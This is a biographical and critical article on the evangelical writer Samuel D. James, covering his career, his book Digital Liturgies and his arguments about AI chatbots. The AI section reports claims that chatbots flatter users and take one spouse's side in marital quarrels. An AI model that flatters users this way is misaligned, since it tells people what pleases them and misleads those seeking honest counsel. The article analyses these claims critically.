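# Samuel D. James: evangelical writer, Crossway editor and technology critic

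## Education, work for the Southern Baptists and the move to Crossway

Samuel D. James is an American evangelical writer and a book editor at Crossway, a Christian publisher in Wheaton, Illinois. Evangelicals are Protestants who stress the authority of the Bible, personal conversion and spreading the Christian message, and James writes mostly for ordinary members of their churches. Most readers know him through *Digital Liturgies*, the title of both his newsletter and his 2023 Crossway book. He argues there that the internet trains what people love and believe, much as worship does, and he has since extended the argument to chatbots.

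James studied philosophy, worked in communications for a church agency, and had moved into Christian publishing by 2018. That background partly explains his audience, readers who want a religious account of everyday technology from someone who shares their theology and works inside institutions they know. He is not a technologist and has no special authority on how AI systems work or how governments should regulate them.

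### Boyce College and the Southern Baptists

James has a BA in philosophy from Boyce College in Louisville, Kentucky, according to his author page at For The Church, a website for people in ministry. Boyce is the undergraduate college of the Southern Baptist Theological Seminary, a school for pastors that dates from 1859. R. Albert Mohler Jr. is president of both. Boyce opened as a Bible school in 1974 and took its present form in 1998. James's author notes do not give his graduation year.

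James's college and seminary both belong to the Southern Baptist Convention (SBC), the nation's largest Protestant denomination (Smietana, 2026, *Willy Rice, Florida pastor and abuse crisis skeptic, elected SBC president*). The SBC runs its own seminaries and the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), where James went to work. In the 2010s, an ERLC press release put the SBC's size at more than 15.8 million members in over 46,000 churches.

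In August 2014, shortly before he took the job, James had a blog at Patheos, a site that hosts writers from many religions. In a post there, *Calvinism's bully problem* (2014), he called himself a Calvinist, meaning that he believes God freely chooses whom to save and does not choose on the basis of any goodness in them, and he criticised other Calvinists. He argued that a bully becomes a "bully problem" when the people around him make it safe to carry on, even if only by staying silent. Calvinists kept silent, he said, because agreeing with a critic from another camp would raise the question of what else their own camp had got wrong. His first example was Mark Driscoll, a well-known pastor whose own church network expelled him within hours of the post. But he gave more of the post to J.D. Hall, a Calvinist pastor from Montana, whom he accused of bullying a theological opponent's teenage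 son on Twitter. He also complained of seminary graduates who used social media to "slander and harass" people they thought heretical. The post is about church culture and offers no theory of the internet, but it already criticises how people behave online.

### At the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission

The ERLC is the SBC's agency for moral and public-policy questions, with offices (at least in those years) in Nashville and Washington. It argues for Southern Baptist positions before lawmakers and courts, and explains moral controversies to the churches. Its trustees chose Russell Moore as its eighth president in 2013, as the evangelical magazine Christianity Today reported in *Russell Moore Replaces Richard Land as Leader of Ethics*. A 2015 profile, *Russell Moore Wants to Keep Christianity Weird*, reported that Moore had a small staff of 25 and a budget of $3 million. It also reported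 that he publicly praised court rulings that protected the religious freedom of Muslims, and celebrated when the Supreme Court let the owners of the Hobby Lobby shops refuse, on religious grounds, to cover some forms of contraception for their staff.

James's title was communications specialist, and For The Church places the job in the president's office, so he worked close to Moore. His author notes don't list his duties. Christianity Today (2020) described how the ERLC, which had relied on a print magazine and a radio programme, dropped the programme, remade the magazine, redesigned its website and started using podcasts and Twitter. Much of that change happened under Daniel Darling, who oversaw communications for Moore. The job may have contributed to James's later interest in online media, but he was blogging about Twitter fights before he is known to have worked there.

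James's own reasons for joining the ERLC were about tone. In *Why I'm Joining the ERLC*, another Patheos post, he wrote that he never wanted to look past the local church, and then described two ways he thought evangelicals went wrong in public argument. Some fell into outrage, which he blamed on arrogance and a lack of empathy and imagination. Others recoiled so hard from the outrage that they gave in to the spirit of the age and had no biblical alternative to offer. He thought the ERLC avoided both errors, and he called its manner "convictional kindness". The phrase was already in use in Moore's circle, and the agency's trustees used it in their farewell to Moore, which The Pathway (2021) printed. James was therefore partly describing his new employer in its own terms. But the first error is recognisably the one he had attacked among Calvinists that August, which suggests that he meant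 what he wrote.

The exact dates of James's job at the ERLC are uncertain. The numbering of posts on the blog suggests that he announced it some time after 30 September 2014, when he published *Rethinking 'Radical'* (2014), a piece prompted by a forthcoming book from the theologian Michael Horton. This is weak evidence, because blogging software usually numbers a post when the writer starts a draft, which can be weeks before publication. The ERLC title also appears beside the August 2014 post on bullying, but this is even weaker evidence, because Patheos attaches one author note to all of a blogger's posts, including old ones. James was at Crossway by July 2018, so he most likely worked at the ERLC between late 2014 and mid-2018, during Moore's presidency, which ended on 1 June 2021. Carpenter (2026), in *Lenow introduced during ERLC annual meeting report*, names Evan Lenow as the agency's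 new president.

### Titles at Crossway

Crossway is a nonprofit that grew out of Good News Publishers, which Clyde and Muriel Dennis started from their home in Minneapolis in 1938. The Crossway name dates from 1978, when the publisher started a book division. The founders' grandson Josh Dennis now runs Crossway. It is best known for the English Standard Version (ESV), a Bible translation, and says it has distributed more than 290 million copies of it.

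James has held at least three titles at Crossway. The first is associate acquisitions editor. An acquisitions editor finds authors and proposals and argues for publishing them. The earliest dated page that lists him in that job is *Behind the Book* (2018), Brooke Ventura's interview with James and Ryan Pazdur, an editor at the rival Christian publisher Zondervan, in the July/August issue of the magazine *Modern Reformation*. James may have started earlier.

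James's second title is developmental and acquisitions editor. A developmental editor works with an author on a manuscript's argument and structure, so the new title suggests that he does more work on the books themselves after the contract is signed. The title appears in his author notes at the Council on Biblical Manhood and Womanhood (CBMW), an evangelical group that teaches distinct roles for men and women, and at The Dispatch, a conservative online magazine. The CBMW note accompanies a book review of 18 June 2024. Both notes mention his book *Digital Liturgies*, so they date from 2023 or later, but either could be newer than the article it accompanies.

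In *Answering Your Questions About AI and Christianity (Part 1)*, a Crossway podcast episode from January 2026, the host, Matt Tully, introduced James as an acquisitions editor and director of content development. This is the third and latest known version of his title. It is better supported than a title in an author note on someone else's website, because Tully is a colleague and was speaking on the company's own programme. Tully did not explain what the directorship involves. The name suggests some responsibility for what Crossway produces beyond single manuscripts, but this is a guess.

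Websites seldom update author notes, so searches for James turn up his older job titles. Even Crossway's *Samuel James* page still lists him as associate acquisitions editor and mentions *Digital Liturgies* only as a newsletter. The C.S. Lewis Institute does the same. Mere Orthodoxy, an online magazine about Christianity, politics and culture, lists James under the title he held in 2018 among the contributors to a forum for America's 250th anniversary in 2026.

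### From proposal to finished book

A book at Crossway usually starts as a proposal. Crossway's *Book Proposals* lists four kinds of nonfiction that the publisher wants: books on critical issues facing Christians, books on the Christian life, books that apply a Christian worldview to some part of human life, and academic or professional volumes for students and pastors. The worldview category includes science and technology, so a book like *Digital Liturgies* would seem to belong there. Crossway does not accept fiction, poetry, art books, collected sermons, popular biographies, end-times prophecy, personal-experience stories or exposés of famous Christians. Authors submit their proposals on a form. If they hear nothing within eight weeks, Crossway has declined the proposal, and it asks them not to write or call to check.

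Editors receive other proposals in person. *Inside Publishing*, from Tyndale, another evangelical publisher, describes how Tyndale's fiction editors meet new writers at conferences, hear their pitches, and sometimes sign them only much later, once the writers have an agent. There is no record of whether James finds authors this way.

When a proposal looks promising, the editor has to decide whether it suits the publisher. James has spoken most directly about this stage. He told Ventura that Crossway asks first what God says about a subject, and then whether the church needs the book now. Both questions rest on the four aims in its mission statement, which he gave as leading readers to faith, helping the church to understand the gospel, bearing witness to God's truth and glorifying Christ. Crossway publishes authors from many denominations, but he placed all of them within the Reformation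 heritage. He wanted readers who saw the Crossway name on a book by an unfamiliar author to know roughly what to expect.

Pazdur's answers in the same interview show that a Christian publisher could do this differently. Zondervan belongs to HarperCollins and has no creed or confession behind its mission. Pazdur described it as a place for discussion among evangelicals that sometimes publishes a little to the left or right of the movement's centre and wants to challenge its readers as well as confirm their views. James's job, as he described it, puts more weight on doctrinal consistency. Both men were speaking for their employers, so the interview is better evidence of how each publisher wants its choices to be seen than of how it makes them. Still, the difference is real enough, and it matters for James's own writing, since he rarely argues for the theology he starts from and at Crossway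 could take it as settled.

The Steve Laube Agency's *Book Contract or Rejection Who Decides* explains why authors sometimes get a warm reply from an acquisitions editor and then a rejection four to eight months later. Laube, a literary agent who spent 11 years at the Christian publisher Bethany House, writes that most publishers put a book through two board meetings, and that the editor does not have the final say at either. The procedure varies between publishers, and Crossway's may be different. James mentioned that editorial, marketing and sales staff all try to judge their work by the company's mission, so the editor is not the only person who applies that test.

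In *The Next Story Introducing the Team*, a post on the Christian author Tim Challies's website, a Zondervan acquisitions editor describes working back and forth with a writer for months after the contract, refining the proposal, structuring the book, clarifying ideas, changing the tone and strengthening the content until the revised manuscript is solid. Throughout, the editor advocates for the author inside the company and passes the company's expectations back to the author. At Tyndale, the acquisitions editor also talks to other editorial staff and the designers as the book takes shape. If James's second title has its usual meaning in publishing, structural work on manuscripts was a formal part of his job by 2024.

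James wrote *Completely Unsolicited, Totally Anecdotal, But Perhaps Marginally Helpful Thoughts on Being a Christian Writer* as advice for aspiring Christian writers. It is on the reading list for the podcast episode *"Digital Liturgies" with Samuel James*, which also covered how the internet has changed publishing.

It is harder to say which books James has edited, because an editor's name rarely appears on the cover and usually appears, if anywhere, in the author's acknowledgments. He contributed to *Scrolling Ourselves to Death* as a writer, not as its editor. Crossway published that book with The Gospel Coalition, a network of evangelical pastors and churches in the Reformed tradition. Crossway, his employer, also published his best-known book, *Digital Liturgies*. This is common in publishing and doesn't count against the book, but a contract with another publisher would have been stronger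 evidence of outside interest.

James's Patheos author note from his ERLC years lists writing for *The Christian Post*, the evangelical news magazine *WORLD* and The Gospel Coalition. By 2018 he was blogging at *Mere Orthodoxy*. Later, while he was still an associate editor, *WORLD* described him as a regular contributor to The Gospel Coalition and to *First Things*, a journal of religion and public life with many Catholic readers and writers. It also credited him with pieces outside the church press, in *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and *National Review*.

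## From cultural essays to a critique of the internet

In his early essays, James blamed bad behaviour on human desires, institutions and parents, and treated the internet mostly as the place where the behaviour happened. By 2022 he was blaming the internet itself, and that became the argument of *Digital Liturgies*.

### Essays and reviews before the book

*The One Ring and Pornography* is probably the earliest piece that bears on James's later theory. The For The Church website, FTC.co, dates it to 2 March without a year, but the author note beside it is from his time at the ERLC. The subtitle reads "Those who worship idols eventually become like the idols they worship." James therefore already held that worship changes the worshipper, though the title names pornography as the danger rather than the web that delivers it.

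In another essay from his ERLC years, for *First Things*, James called the young men of the time "lost boys". Patheos' *The Case Against the Internet* later cited that essay as evidence that the internet had stolen a generation of young men and that the world would be better off without it, a stronger position than he has ever taken.

In 2017 James reviewed *How to Think*, by the literary scholar Alan Jacobs, for Mere Orthodoxy. He opened with a Facebook argument in which a friend, who knew he was a conservative, lost patience and told him "You sound like one of them", meaning progressives. James saw that anything he said next would count as further proof. He followed Jacobs in holding that people think badly largely because they want to, and above all because they want to belong to a group that keeps out the people they dislike. James added a religious reason. People who don't trust God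 to put things right in the end, he wrote, treat anyone with wrong beliefs as a threat. His homeschool curriculum, for example, had warned pupils never to open the door to Mormons or Jehovah's Witnesses. Although he traced the problem to the will, he also said that social media makes it almost impossible to see people as more than their ideas, and he advised against reading the book between refreshes of Twitter.

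James's First Things essay *The HR-ification of the Public Square* is about *The Atlantic*'s firing of Kevin Williamson, a conservative columnist, over his views on abortion. The essay is undated, but WORLD's *When cancel culture comes to newsrooms* places the firing after March 2018. James argued that Williamson threatened only the magazine's human resources department, not the women who worked there. He wrote that such departments exist to enforce conformity and avoid lawsuits, and that public life had come to resemble one, with online shaming and calls for people to be fired over tweets.

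Five years later James blamed the same behaviour on technology rather than the personnel office. In Crossway's *Why You Can’t Stop Looking at Your Phone*, a 2023 podcast episode about his book, he said that his generation had grown up with buttons that mute, block and delete, and had come to expect that they could make anyone who offends them go away.

His review of *The Coddling of the American Mind* (2018), by the lawyer Greg Lukianoff and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, falls somewhere between these positions. Writing again in Mere Orthodoxy, James called it a book about parenting, though most readers took it to be about free speech on campus. Haidt and Lukianoff argue that people are "antifragile", meaning they need difficulty to grow stronger, much as an immune system does, and that parents who remove every risk leave their children anxious and quick to see enemies. James linked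 parents' fear to screen use, writing that a parent who pictures kidnappers on the pavement will find it hard to worry about a child who spends the weekend on the sofa scrolling through Instagram. He thought the book's proposals were weaker than its critique and offered his own, which was that churches should stop working like petrol stations that fill people up on Sunday and send them off again, and become a "central hub of embodied spiritual practices". He proposed roughly the same remedy for the internet in 2023.

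By April 2022 James's emphasis had shifted to the internet. *The Internet Is Pornographically-Shaped* (James, 2022), which the Aquila Report reposted that month, discusses the old proverb that you can't stop birds flying over your head, but you can stop them nesting there. James wrote that the proverb works because a passing desire is different from its immediate fulfilment, and that digital technology is designed to close the gap between them. He was drawing on the Christian writer Alan Noble, who had described how much power online pornography seems to give its user. James's essay is about digital technology in general, and it already uses the phrase "the liturgy of the Internet".

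*Untangling Theology from Digital Technology* (James, 2022) appeared in December of that year. It opens with an influential pastor's book on the end times, which said that the European Union was an instrument of Satan and would swallow all of Europe. Britain voted to leave a few months after the book appeared, and James jokes that Satan "had simply not seen Brexit coming."

He kept writing about his other subjects. Mere Orthodoxy's list of his work includes pieces on the basketball player Dwyane Wade's transgender child, on a history of the baby boomers, and on *It's a Wonderful Life* as a film about male despair.

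### The newsletter and the bylines

James publishes the newsletter *Digital Liturgies* on Substack. Its start date is not on record, but it was running by July 2023, when a trade review of the book named James as the newsletter's author. Reletter's listing for advertisers shows 344 issues, at two a week, some of them for paying readers only. The newsletter covers technology among other subjects. Recent issues include a series on reaching "lost young men", a phrase close to the one he had used at the ERLC, and a piece on why video footage seldom changes anyone's mind.

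James has published essays in *First Things* and Mere Orthodoxy. The evidence that he has written for *The Wall Street Journal*, *National Review*, *Time* and The Gospel Coalition is weaker. It comes from author notes and introductions, such as the one in Stewart's interview for *The Christian Post*, *Author of ‘Digital Liturgies’ on how Christians can live wisely*. The Gospel Coalition has also interviewed James about *Digital Liturgies*, but that doesn't show that he has written for it.

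### The argument of *Digital Liturgies*

Crossway, James's employer, published the book in September 2023. Its two central claims, quoted in Patheos' *The Internet Melts Your Brain*, are that the Bible contains the wisdom people need to live well before God and that the internet is a "habitat that makes such wisdom seem like foolishness". According to Salvo's *No Habitat for Humanity*, James uses "internet", "web", "social media" and "digital technology" all to mean the disembodied environment that people enter through connected devices to find information, relationships and media.

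James's critique begins with the claim that technology is not neutral. He told Matt Tully on the Crossway podcast that a new machine changes what people think ought to be possible. Jets can cover the distance from Louisville, where James lives, to Crossway's offices in Wheaton in just over an hour, and within a few years people expect that kind of travel from an effective company. He also mentioned a history of the clock in which colonisers put a large clock in the middle of a conquered town to remind the inhabitants whose time they were living on. He thinks a clock is morally harmless, but that people still learn something about who they are from it.

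The internet differs from clocks and jets partly because people can no longer walk away from it. James describes a change "from tool to ambience". Going online once meant choosing to sit down at a machine in the corner of a room and tie up the phone line. Afterward, people got up and did something else. Because of the smartphone, people now have to make a deliberate choice to be offline.

James thinks that God gave people bodies, parents and home towns they did not choose, and that wisdom means living in line with those facts. Online, people meet as names and pictures, and they can remove whatever they dislike. He argues that long practice in such a place makes the unchosen world feel like an imposition. He traces five habits of thought to this practice: authenticity, outrage, shame, consumption and meaninglessness. He calls them digital liturgies because they train people by repetition,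 as a church service does.

His remedy is also physical. James told Tully that he used to think change began with strong feelings, which would make right action come naturally, but that he now thinks habit is the missing element. In the Old Testament God gave the Israelites festivals, a Sabbath, special clothing and a temple as well as commandments. Christians have baptism, communion, singing and each other's company on Sunday, so James objects when people give up church for a livestream because they can hear the sermon at home. This view rests on the doctrine that Jesus rose with a body and still has one, so the body cannot be an obstacle that people need to escape.

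James offers modest practical advice, suggesting that people telephone a friend instead of texting, ask someone to lunch, and begin with an hour a day away from the phone. He and his wife change each other's social media passwords when one of them needs a break. To judge particular technologies, he borrows the Christian writer Andy Crouch's distinction between instruments and devices. A bicycle is an instrument because it adds to what the rider's body can do but still requires pedaling, whereas a device does the work for the person.

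### How the authenticity liturgy works

In his account of authenticity, James traces a belief to the form of the internet. When two strangers meet online, neither knows the other's family, town or qualifications, so they lack the usual grounds for trust. James thinks personal stories take the place of those grounds. Stories stir emotion, and emotion has unusual influence where people meet only as minds. The person with the most compelling story therefore wins, and an argument counts for little against someone's felt experience. His summary of the result, "My story is my truth", appears in Outreach Magazine's *5 Ways the Digital Age Is Changing Digital Age Thinking*.

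James says that people who argue this way every day come to believe in expressive individualism, the idea that the real self lies in a person's feelings and that a good life consists in expressing them. He thinks the internet has spread this idea more effectively than schools or politics, and that it also pushes people to perform. He admitted to Tully that he goes online to look like an expert when he feels least sure of himself, and he called most of what people post "a kind of commercial of the self".

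James tells of a man who quarrelled with him on Twitter and then blocked him. Months later the man came up to him in a restaurant, shook his hand and wished him a great day. James went home and found that he was still blocked. He says that the man's online and in-person selves were both real, and that each setting brought out a different part of the same person.

His most contested example is gender. Drawing on Abigail Shrier's *Irreversible Damage*, he says that many teenagers who announce a transgender identity have first found an online community that taught them to put their own experience above their parents' objections. He calls this Shrier's "clinical research", but she is a journalist who relied heavily on interviews with parents, and critics have disputed the book's account from the start. The example illustrates how the liturgy would work if James is right, but it is poor evidence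 that the internet caused the rise in teenagers identifying as transgender.

James's answer to authenticity is that people receive an identity from God and do not have to invent one. He defines freedom as being what one was made to be, and he thinks trying to invent an identity has left his own generation exhausted.

### The web as pornography

James's best-known claim is that the web is "pornographically shaped". Pornography, he explained to The European Conservative, turns an experience between two people into a product that someone else can consume alone and discard. He thinks the web does the same to travel, friendship, beauty and conversation, not that it contains a lot of pornography or that everything on it is obscene. He told Stewart that "Livestreaming is to church what porn is to sex." He also points out that people already call pictures of landscapes "earth porn" and pictures of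 dinner "food porn".

The comparison fits some of the web very well. A person scrolling through strangers' holidays is consuming other people's lives in private, with an endless supply of new ones. But it fits a video call to a sick parent badly, because both people are taking part in the experience rather than watching it from outside. James calls such calls a blessing. His comparison therefore describes the feed, the stream of other people's posts, and he extends it to the whole internet without much argument.

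### Sources and reviews

James told The European Conservative that Nicholas Carr's *The Shallows*, a book about the internet's effects on the brain, was "a very influential work for my book". He takes from Carr the point that the brain is easily reshaped, and the finding that people read more shallowly on screens than in books. As an example, he told Stewart that a reader had just accused him of holding views that his articles on singleness expressly rejected. He said that before reading Carr he would have decided that people can't read, but now he puts much of the blame on the medium. He credits the media theorists Marshall McLuhan and Neil Postman for the principle that no technology is neutral.

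James did not mention the philosopher James K. A. Smith to Tully or to Stewart, although Smith, who writes about worship and habit, might seem the obvious source for the word "liturgies". Jeffrey Bilbro, an English professor, complained in his Christianity Today review, *Online Content Runs from Good to Bad* (2023), that the book's conclusion does not refer readers to Smith or to others who have written well on Christian habits.

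Bilbro liked much of the book and thought the chapter on pornography was perhaps the best. His main criticism is that James forgets his own theory. If repeated practice forms people more deeply than ideas do, a reminder at the end of each chapter that identity is found in Christ will not undo hours of daily scrolling. Bilbro wanted James to recommend rival practices, and suspected that he held back for fear of sounding like a Luddite. He added that very few people really need a smartphone with internet access. On the podcast James agreed that teaching is not enough without habits, so the two men differ mainly over how fully the book applies that principle and how drastic the habits should be.

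Publishers Weekly's review of *Digital Liturgies* (2023) was more positive about the book's practical side. It found the case that technology isn't neutral convincing and the suggestions, such as a lunch hour without devices, reasonable. *Salvo*'s reviewer, a headmaster who has co-written a book on technology, disputed nothing and recommended the book as an accessible introduction. The Patheos reviewer thought it offered nothing new but combined other people's ideas well, which is fair, given how readily James names his sources. Most of these reviewers share James's faith and many of his worries, and none tested his causal claims.

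### Is the form to blame?

Many Christians would object that a phone can hold a Bible or pornography, and that James blames the machine for what people choose to do with it. The objection has some theological force, since Christians believe that sin comes from the heart, and James had said much the same about bad thinking in 2017.

James replied to Stewart that "something can be used for good or ill and still not be neutral". He said that what a technology makes possible shapes even the wish to use it well. A phone that can broadcast private moments gives its owner the idea that they are worth broadcasting, before the owner has chosen anything to post. James also holds users responsible. The human brain can change in both directions, so people can resist. He told Stewart about a pastor friend in North Carolina who posts encouraging quotations on Facebook and keeps most of his attention for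 his family and church. Plough praised James for this balance between blaming the technology and blaming the heart.

His reply shows that a website's content is not the only thing that matters, but not that the effects are as strong or as general as the five liturgies require. Apart from Carr, James relies mainly on anecdotes and timing. He cites the psychologist Jean Twenge for a rise in depression and anxiety among the young from about 2008 to 2010, when the iPhone was new, and says that this is no coincidence. But those were also the years of a severe recession, and the timing alone doesn't show that the iPhone caused the rise.

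There is also some doubt about which "form" is at fault. In a 2022 essay on social media, Haidt proposed regulating the companies. James admired the essay but said on the Crossway podcast that Haidt underestimates the power of the technologies themselves. Yet many of James's own examples, such as notifications, endless scrolling and rankings that bury careful writing, are features that companies chose and could remove, or that a law could restrict. Email and online encyclopedias are just as disembodied but produce far less outrage. James also called TikTok "irredeemable", which suggests he thinks some platforms are much worse than others. His reply to the objection therefore works better against particular platforms than against the internet as a whole.

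Crossway published a paperback of *Digital Liturgies* with study questions on 7 January 2025, according to a listing by the bookseller The Nile. The questions make the book easier to use in church groups. James's chapter in *Scrolling Ourselves to Death* appeared the same year. The collection's title adapts that of Postman's *Amusing Ourselves to Death*, which James had recommended to church leaders in *Cultivating Digital Discernment* as "stunningly prescient".

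## How James came to write about AI, and what James argues

James came to AI through his writing about the internet, and he mostly treats chatbots as a further stage of what he criticised in *Digital Liturgies*. The 2023 Crossway podcast about the book opened with the rise of ChatGPT, so he was discussing AI in public that year, but it is uncertain when he first wrote about it in his newsletter. His earliest dated essay on AI is *If You Ask A.I. for Marriage Advice* (James, 2025). In its full title, he warns that the chatbot will probably recommend divorce. The essay began as a newsletter post, and Mere Orthodoxy republished it on 21 October 2025.

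Most of his other known comments on AI come from a few weeks around the start of 2026. On 26 and 28 January, Crossway released a two-part podcast in which he and a fellow acquisitions editor, Shane Morris, answered listeners' questions. James mentioned there that he had just written an article for Desiring God, the website of the pastor John Piper's ministry. In that article, *How Is AI Shaping You?*, he explained that he had spent a couple of years speaking to thousands of people about digital technology, and that they asked what he thought of AI far more often than anything else. Their questions, then, were part of the reason he took up the subject. The two newer pieces on Mere Orthodoxy's list of his work are on other subjects.

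### Marriage advice from Reddit

The first of two pieces of evidence in James's marriage essay was a chart by a user of the online forum Reddit, who had counted the kinds of comment people leave on requests for relationship advice there. Even in 2010, comments urging people to end the relationship were about four times as common as comments suggesting compromise. Their share has risen since, especially after 2020, and they are now about three times as common as advice to communicate. As an example, James described a woman who complained that her boyfriend had felt sorry for himself after her medical procedure. The top replies called him pathetic and told her to dump him.

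James attributed the trend partly to the mute and block buttons he had criticised in his book, because people come to want the same exit from a difficult partner. He added that men see the worst of feminism every day and women the worst of masculinity, so each sex distrusts the other.

His second piece of evidence was an Axios report that the major chatbots often draw on Reddit, which ranked second to YouTube among their sources. James concluded that anyone who asks a chatbot whether to divorce will tend to get the answer Reddit users would give.

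That conclusion is an inference, since James reported no test in which anyone asked a chatbot about marriage. He also blurred the difference between training on Reddit and looking things up there, writing in one sentence that AI companies use Reddit to train their bots and in the next that the bots' answers pull from it. Developers train a model before anyone uses it, by adjusting it on a huge body of text. But a chatbot can also pull from a site by looking up a page while it answers and citing it. The Axios ranking, as James described it, sounds more like a count of citations. The slide he quoted from Reddit's chief executive, which called today's conversations "tomorrow's search results", also seems to be about citation. If the ranking did count citations, it shows little about what the models learned in training.

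On the podcast, James made a stronger version of the claim, telling Crossway's Matt Tully that a "meta-analysis" of the sources behind AI answers to relationship questions had put Reddit first. He did not name the analysis. He may have been recalling the Axios ranking, but that ranking put Reddit second, and in his own earlier account it covered chatbots' answers in general, so the earlier version is safer to rely on.

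James also argued that chatbots flatter their users, which does not fit easily with the Reddit claim. If a wife wants to save her marriage, a chatbot that flatters her should encourage her, while one that copies Reddit should tell her to leave. James connected the two claims by supposing that a model learns from Reddit that leaving pleases people most.

The flattery claim has better support by itself. FlowingData (2025) quotes a report by the news site Futurism on ChatGPT's part in couples' break-ups, in which an interviewee said that a good therapist makes people see their blind spots and does not just keep telling them they are right. This supports the worry that a chatbot gets one spouse's account of a quarrel and takes that spouse's side, which is a narrower worry than the one in the essay's title. James conceded in the essay that chatbots can and do recommend better things than divorce.

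### Data and wisdom

A listener in Singapore asked the podcast whether Christians could use AI for Bible study or spiritual guidance. James began his answer by explaining how a large language model (LLM) works, but he said incorrectly that the computer is "scanning the entire internet" for words that match the question. In Gordon College's *Can AI Chatbots Reflect the Image of God?*, the computer scientist Derek Schuurman explains more accurately that chatbots process large sets of data, build statistical models from them, and use the models to put words together in reply. An LLM doesn't need to go back to the web for each answer, although many chatbots can run a web search as an extra step, which is closer to what James described. James's explanation was partly right, since he also used the word "trained" in the same answer.

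James compared asking a chatbot for advice to sitting in a dark room and putting personal questions to a shadow. Correcting his mistake strengthens this comparison, because a user can open the links from a web search but cannot trace a sentence that a model has composed from patterns in billions of other sentences. But it weakens his claim that a Christian will simply get Reddit's secular opinions. A user can say that he is a Christian and ask for an answer on that basis, and the model will usually write one, though James is right that this does not make it a pastor.

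He added that an LLM can give people data but not wisdom. He was happy for a Christian to ask one for the top twenty Bible verses about forgiveness, and thought it might even interpret them fairly well and suggest how to apply them. But he objected to then asking it whether to forgive a particular person for a particular wrong.

James defined wisdom in the Desiring God article as the "development of our character toward Christ", which lets people think, feel and choose rightly in situations the Bible doesn't specifically address. This definition implies that a machine cannot supply wisdom, however good its answers become, and neither can a book. The definition is therefore little help in judging whether a piece of advice is sound.

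Another Christian writer uses more categories than James. Christianity Today's *AI Offers Information. God Offers Wisdom* (2025) is by a former Marine Corps intelligence officer who organised data into information and analysed it into knowledge. Senior officers then drew on that knowledge and the wisdom of experience to decide what to do. Much of what people ask of chatbots, such as a summary or an explanation, falls in the middle of that scale and has no obvious place in James's two categories.

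Tully raised the good objection that humans wrote the text an LLM is trained on, so its answers may be a kind of collected human wisdom. James replied that data from humans is not a human. He imagined someone who took over the care of your children and followed the parenting books, but had no relationship with the children and did not want one. Nobody would call that person a parent. In the article, he imagined a would-be church counsellor who loves only himself, has no wish to pray for anyone and has no patience with people who struggle. Any church would turn him away, and James thinks a chatbot has the same disqualifying traits and no others.

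James has two complaints here, one about the source of the advice and one about the lack of a relationship. Tully suggested a model trained only on trusted Reformed theology, which would largely answer the first. Morris, who took the question, said such a model could be a very useful search engine for the church fathers but no substitute for human wisdom. It would not supply a relationship, so the comparison with the counsellor is James's better argument. That comparison is a little unfair, though, because a church would reject the man partly for his selfishness, and a chatbot's lack of love is not selfishness.

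### From a fitness plan to "Am I a good father?"

James says Christians must always tell human from inhuman, and he calls this a foundational principle. He takes it from Psalm 115, which mocks idols that have mouths but cannot speak and eyes but cannot see. He thinks an idol deceives people because it looks alive, which makes it easier to trust. The psalm also says that those who make idols become like them, an idea James had used in the subtitle of his early essay on pornography.

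In Crossway's *Answering Your Questions About AI and Christianity (Part 2)*, Morris asked James whether a machine producing sentences like "I feel your pain" was the kind of lie he had in mind. James said it was, and that calling something human when it is not is idolatry. When Morris asked whether this ruled out chatbots altogether, James said it did not and gave an example from his own life.

James had recently told an AI program his height and age and asked it to build him a fitness programme. He regards the result as data, which he could compare with other programmes, try for a month and drop if his knees hurt. If he had gone on to ask whether he was taking care of himself, and then "Am I a good father?", the answer would have been based only on what he had typed, and would probably have been kind. A "yes" could comfort him only if he took it as the opinion of someone who knew him and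 whose approval was worth having. On James's account, he would then be treating the machine as a person.

The extremes in James's example are clear, but the cases between them are not. A fitness plan involves some judgement, such as how hard a man of his age should train, so "data" isn't quite the right word for it. James's phrase for the wrong kind of request, "Affirm me", suggests a better distinction, between help with a task and reassurance about oneself. Some cases would still be hard to classify, such as a father who describes shouting at his son and asks for criticism rather than comfort.

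The charge of idolatry is also broader than it needs to be. James said on the podcast that giving animate attributes to an inanimate thing is always a species of idolatry. Taken literally, that would include a child treating a teddy bear as alive. In the article he more carefully called it a symptom. The psalm is about trust as well as mistaken identity, and the father in the example would be misplacing his trust. James is not alone in using religious terms. A writer for the Social Science Research Council has pointed out that religions have the most developed ideas about lasting relationships with beings nobody can see, and suggested that chatbots may be moving into territory that used to belong to religion.

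### Why relationships worry James most

James worries about the fitness plan too, but only because of what it might lead to. He uses the term "plausibility structure" for the way accepting one technology makes the next step seem normal. A smartphone makes it easier to join social media, and social media makes it easier to send a friend a like than to call. He credits Andy Crouch with the remark that technology tends to turn every "can" into a "should". A young woman who has gotten a fitness plan from a chatbot may see no reason not to ask it whether she should date a certain man.

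He told Morris and Tully that he was not nearly as concerned about AI's effect on jobs, or about AI art and music. He reasoned that anyone who tires of AI films can choose from millions made by humans, but a lonely person who wants conversation or romance may have nowhere else to go. He thinks this is especially true of people now in their teens and twenties, and of the children after them, who find it hard to connect with other people and very easy to use technology. Each use of AI for company then makes it easier to think of human contact as optional.

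From this he predicted that therapy, friendship and sexual relationships would become the most important consumer uses of AI. The evidence is mixed. Harvard Business Review ranked therapy and companionship as the top use in both 2025 and 2026, according to The Gospel Coalition. But the ranking counts the two as one use, and someone who wants help with anxiety isn't necessarily looking for a friend. Tully had opened the podcast with a Microsoft study of 37 million conversations with its Copilot chatbot. Searching for information was still the most popular use, although requests for personal advice had clearly risen.

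Surveys show that many people have tried AI for company. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) reports that 72 percent of teenagers have used an AI companion. In another article, Christianity Today cited a finding that one in five high school students, or their friends, had used a bot for a romantic relationship, and a study of 1,000 American adults in which about 28 percent reported at least one intimate relationship with an AI system. These numbers are high, but they measure how many people have ever used AI in these ways, not how much of all AI use is of this kind. The student figure also includes friends, and James's own figure, that about 25 percent of Americans have used a bot for therapy or would be open to it, combines actual users with people who are only willing to try.

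James also pointed to OpenAI head Sam Altman's announcement that ChatGPT would offer users a sexually explicit option. He took it as an admission that this was where the money would be. That reads a lot into one announcement, which is evidence of what a company hopes to sell, not of what most customers want. Christianity Today reported that Altman was surprised by the growing interest in AI relationships. James is probably right that these uses are growing, but it is much less certain that they will become the main uses of AI.

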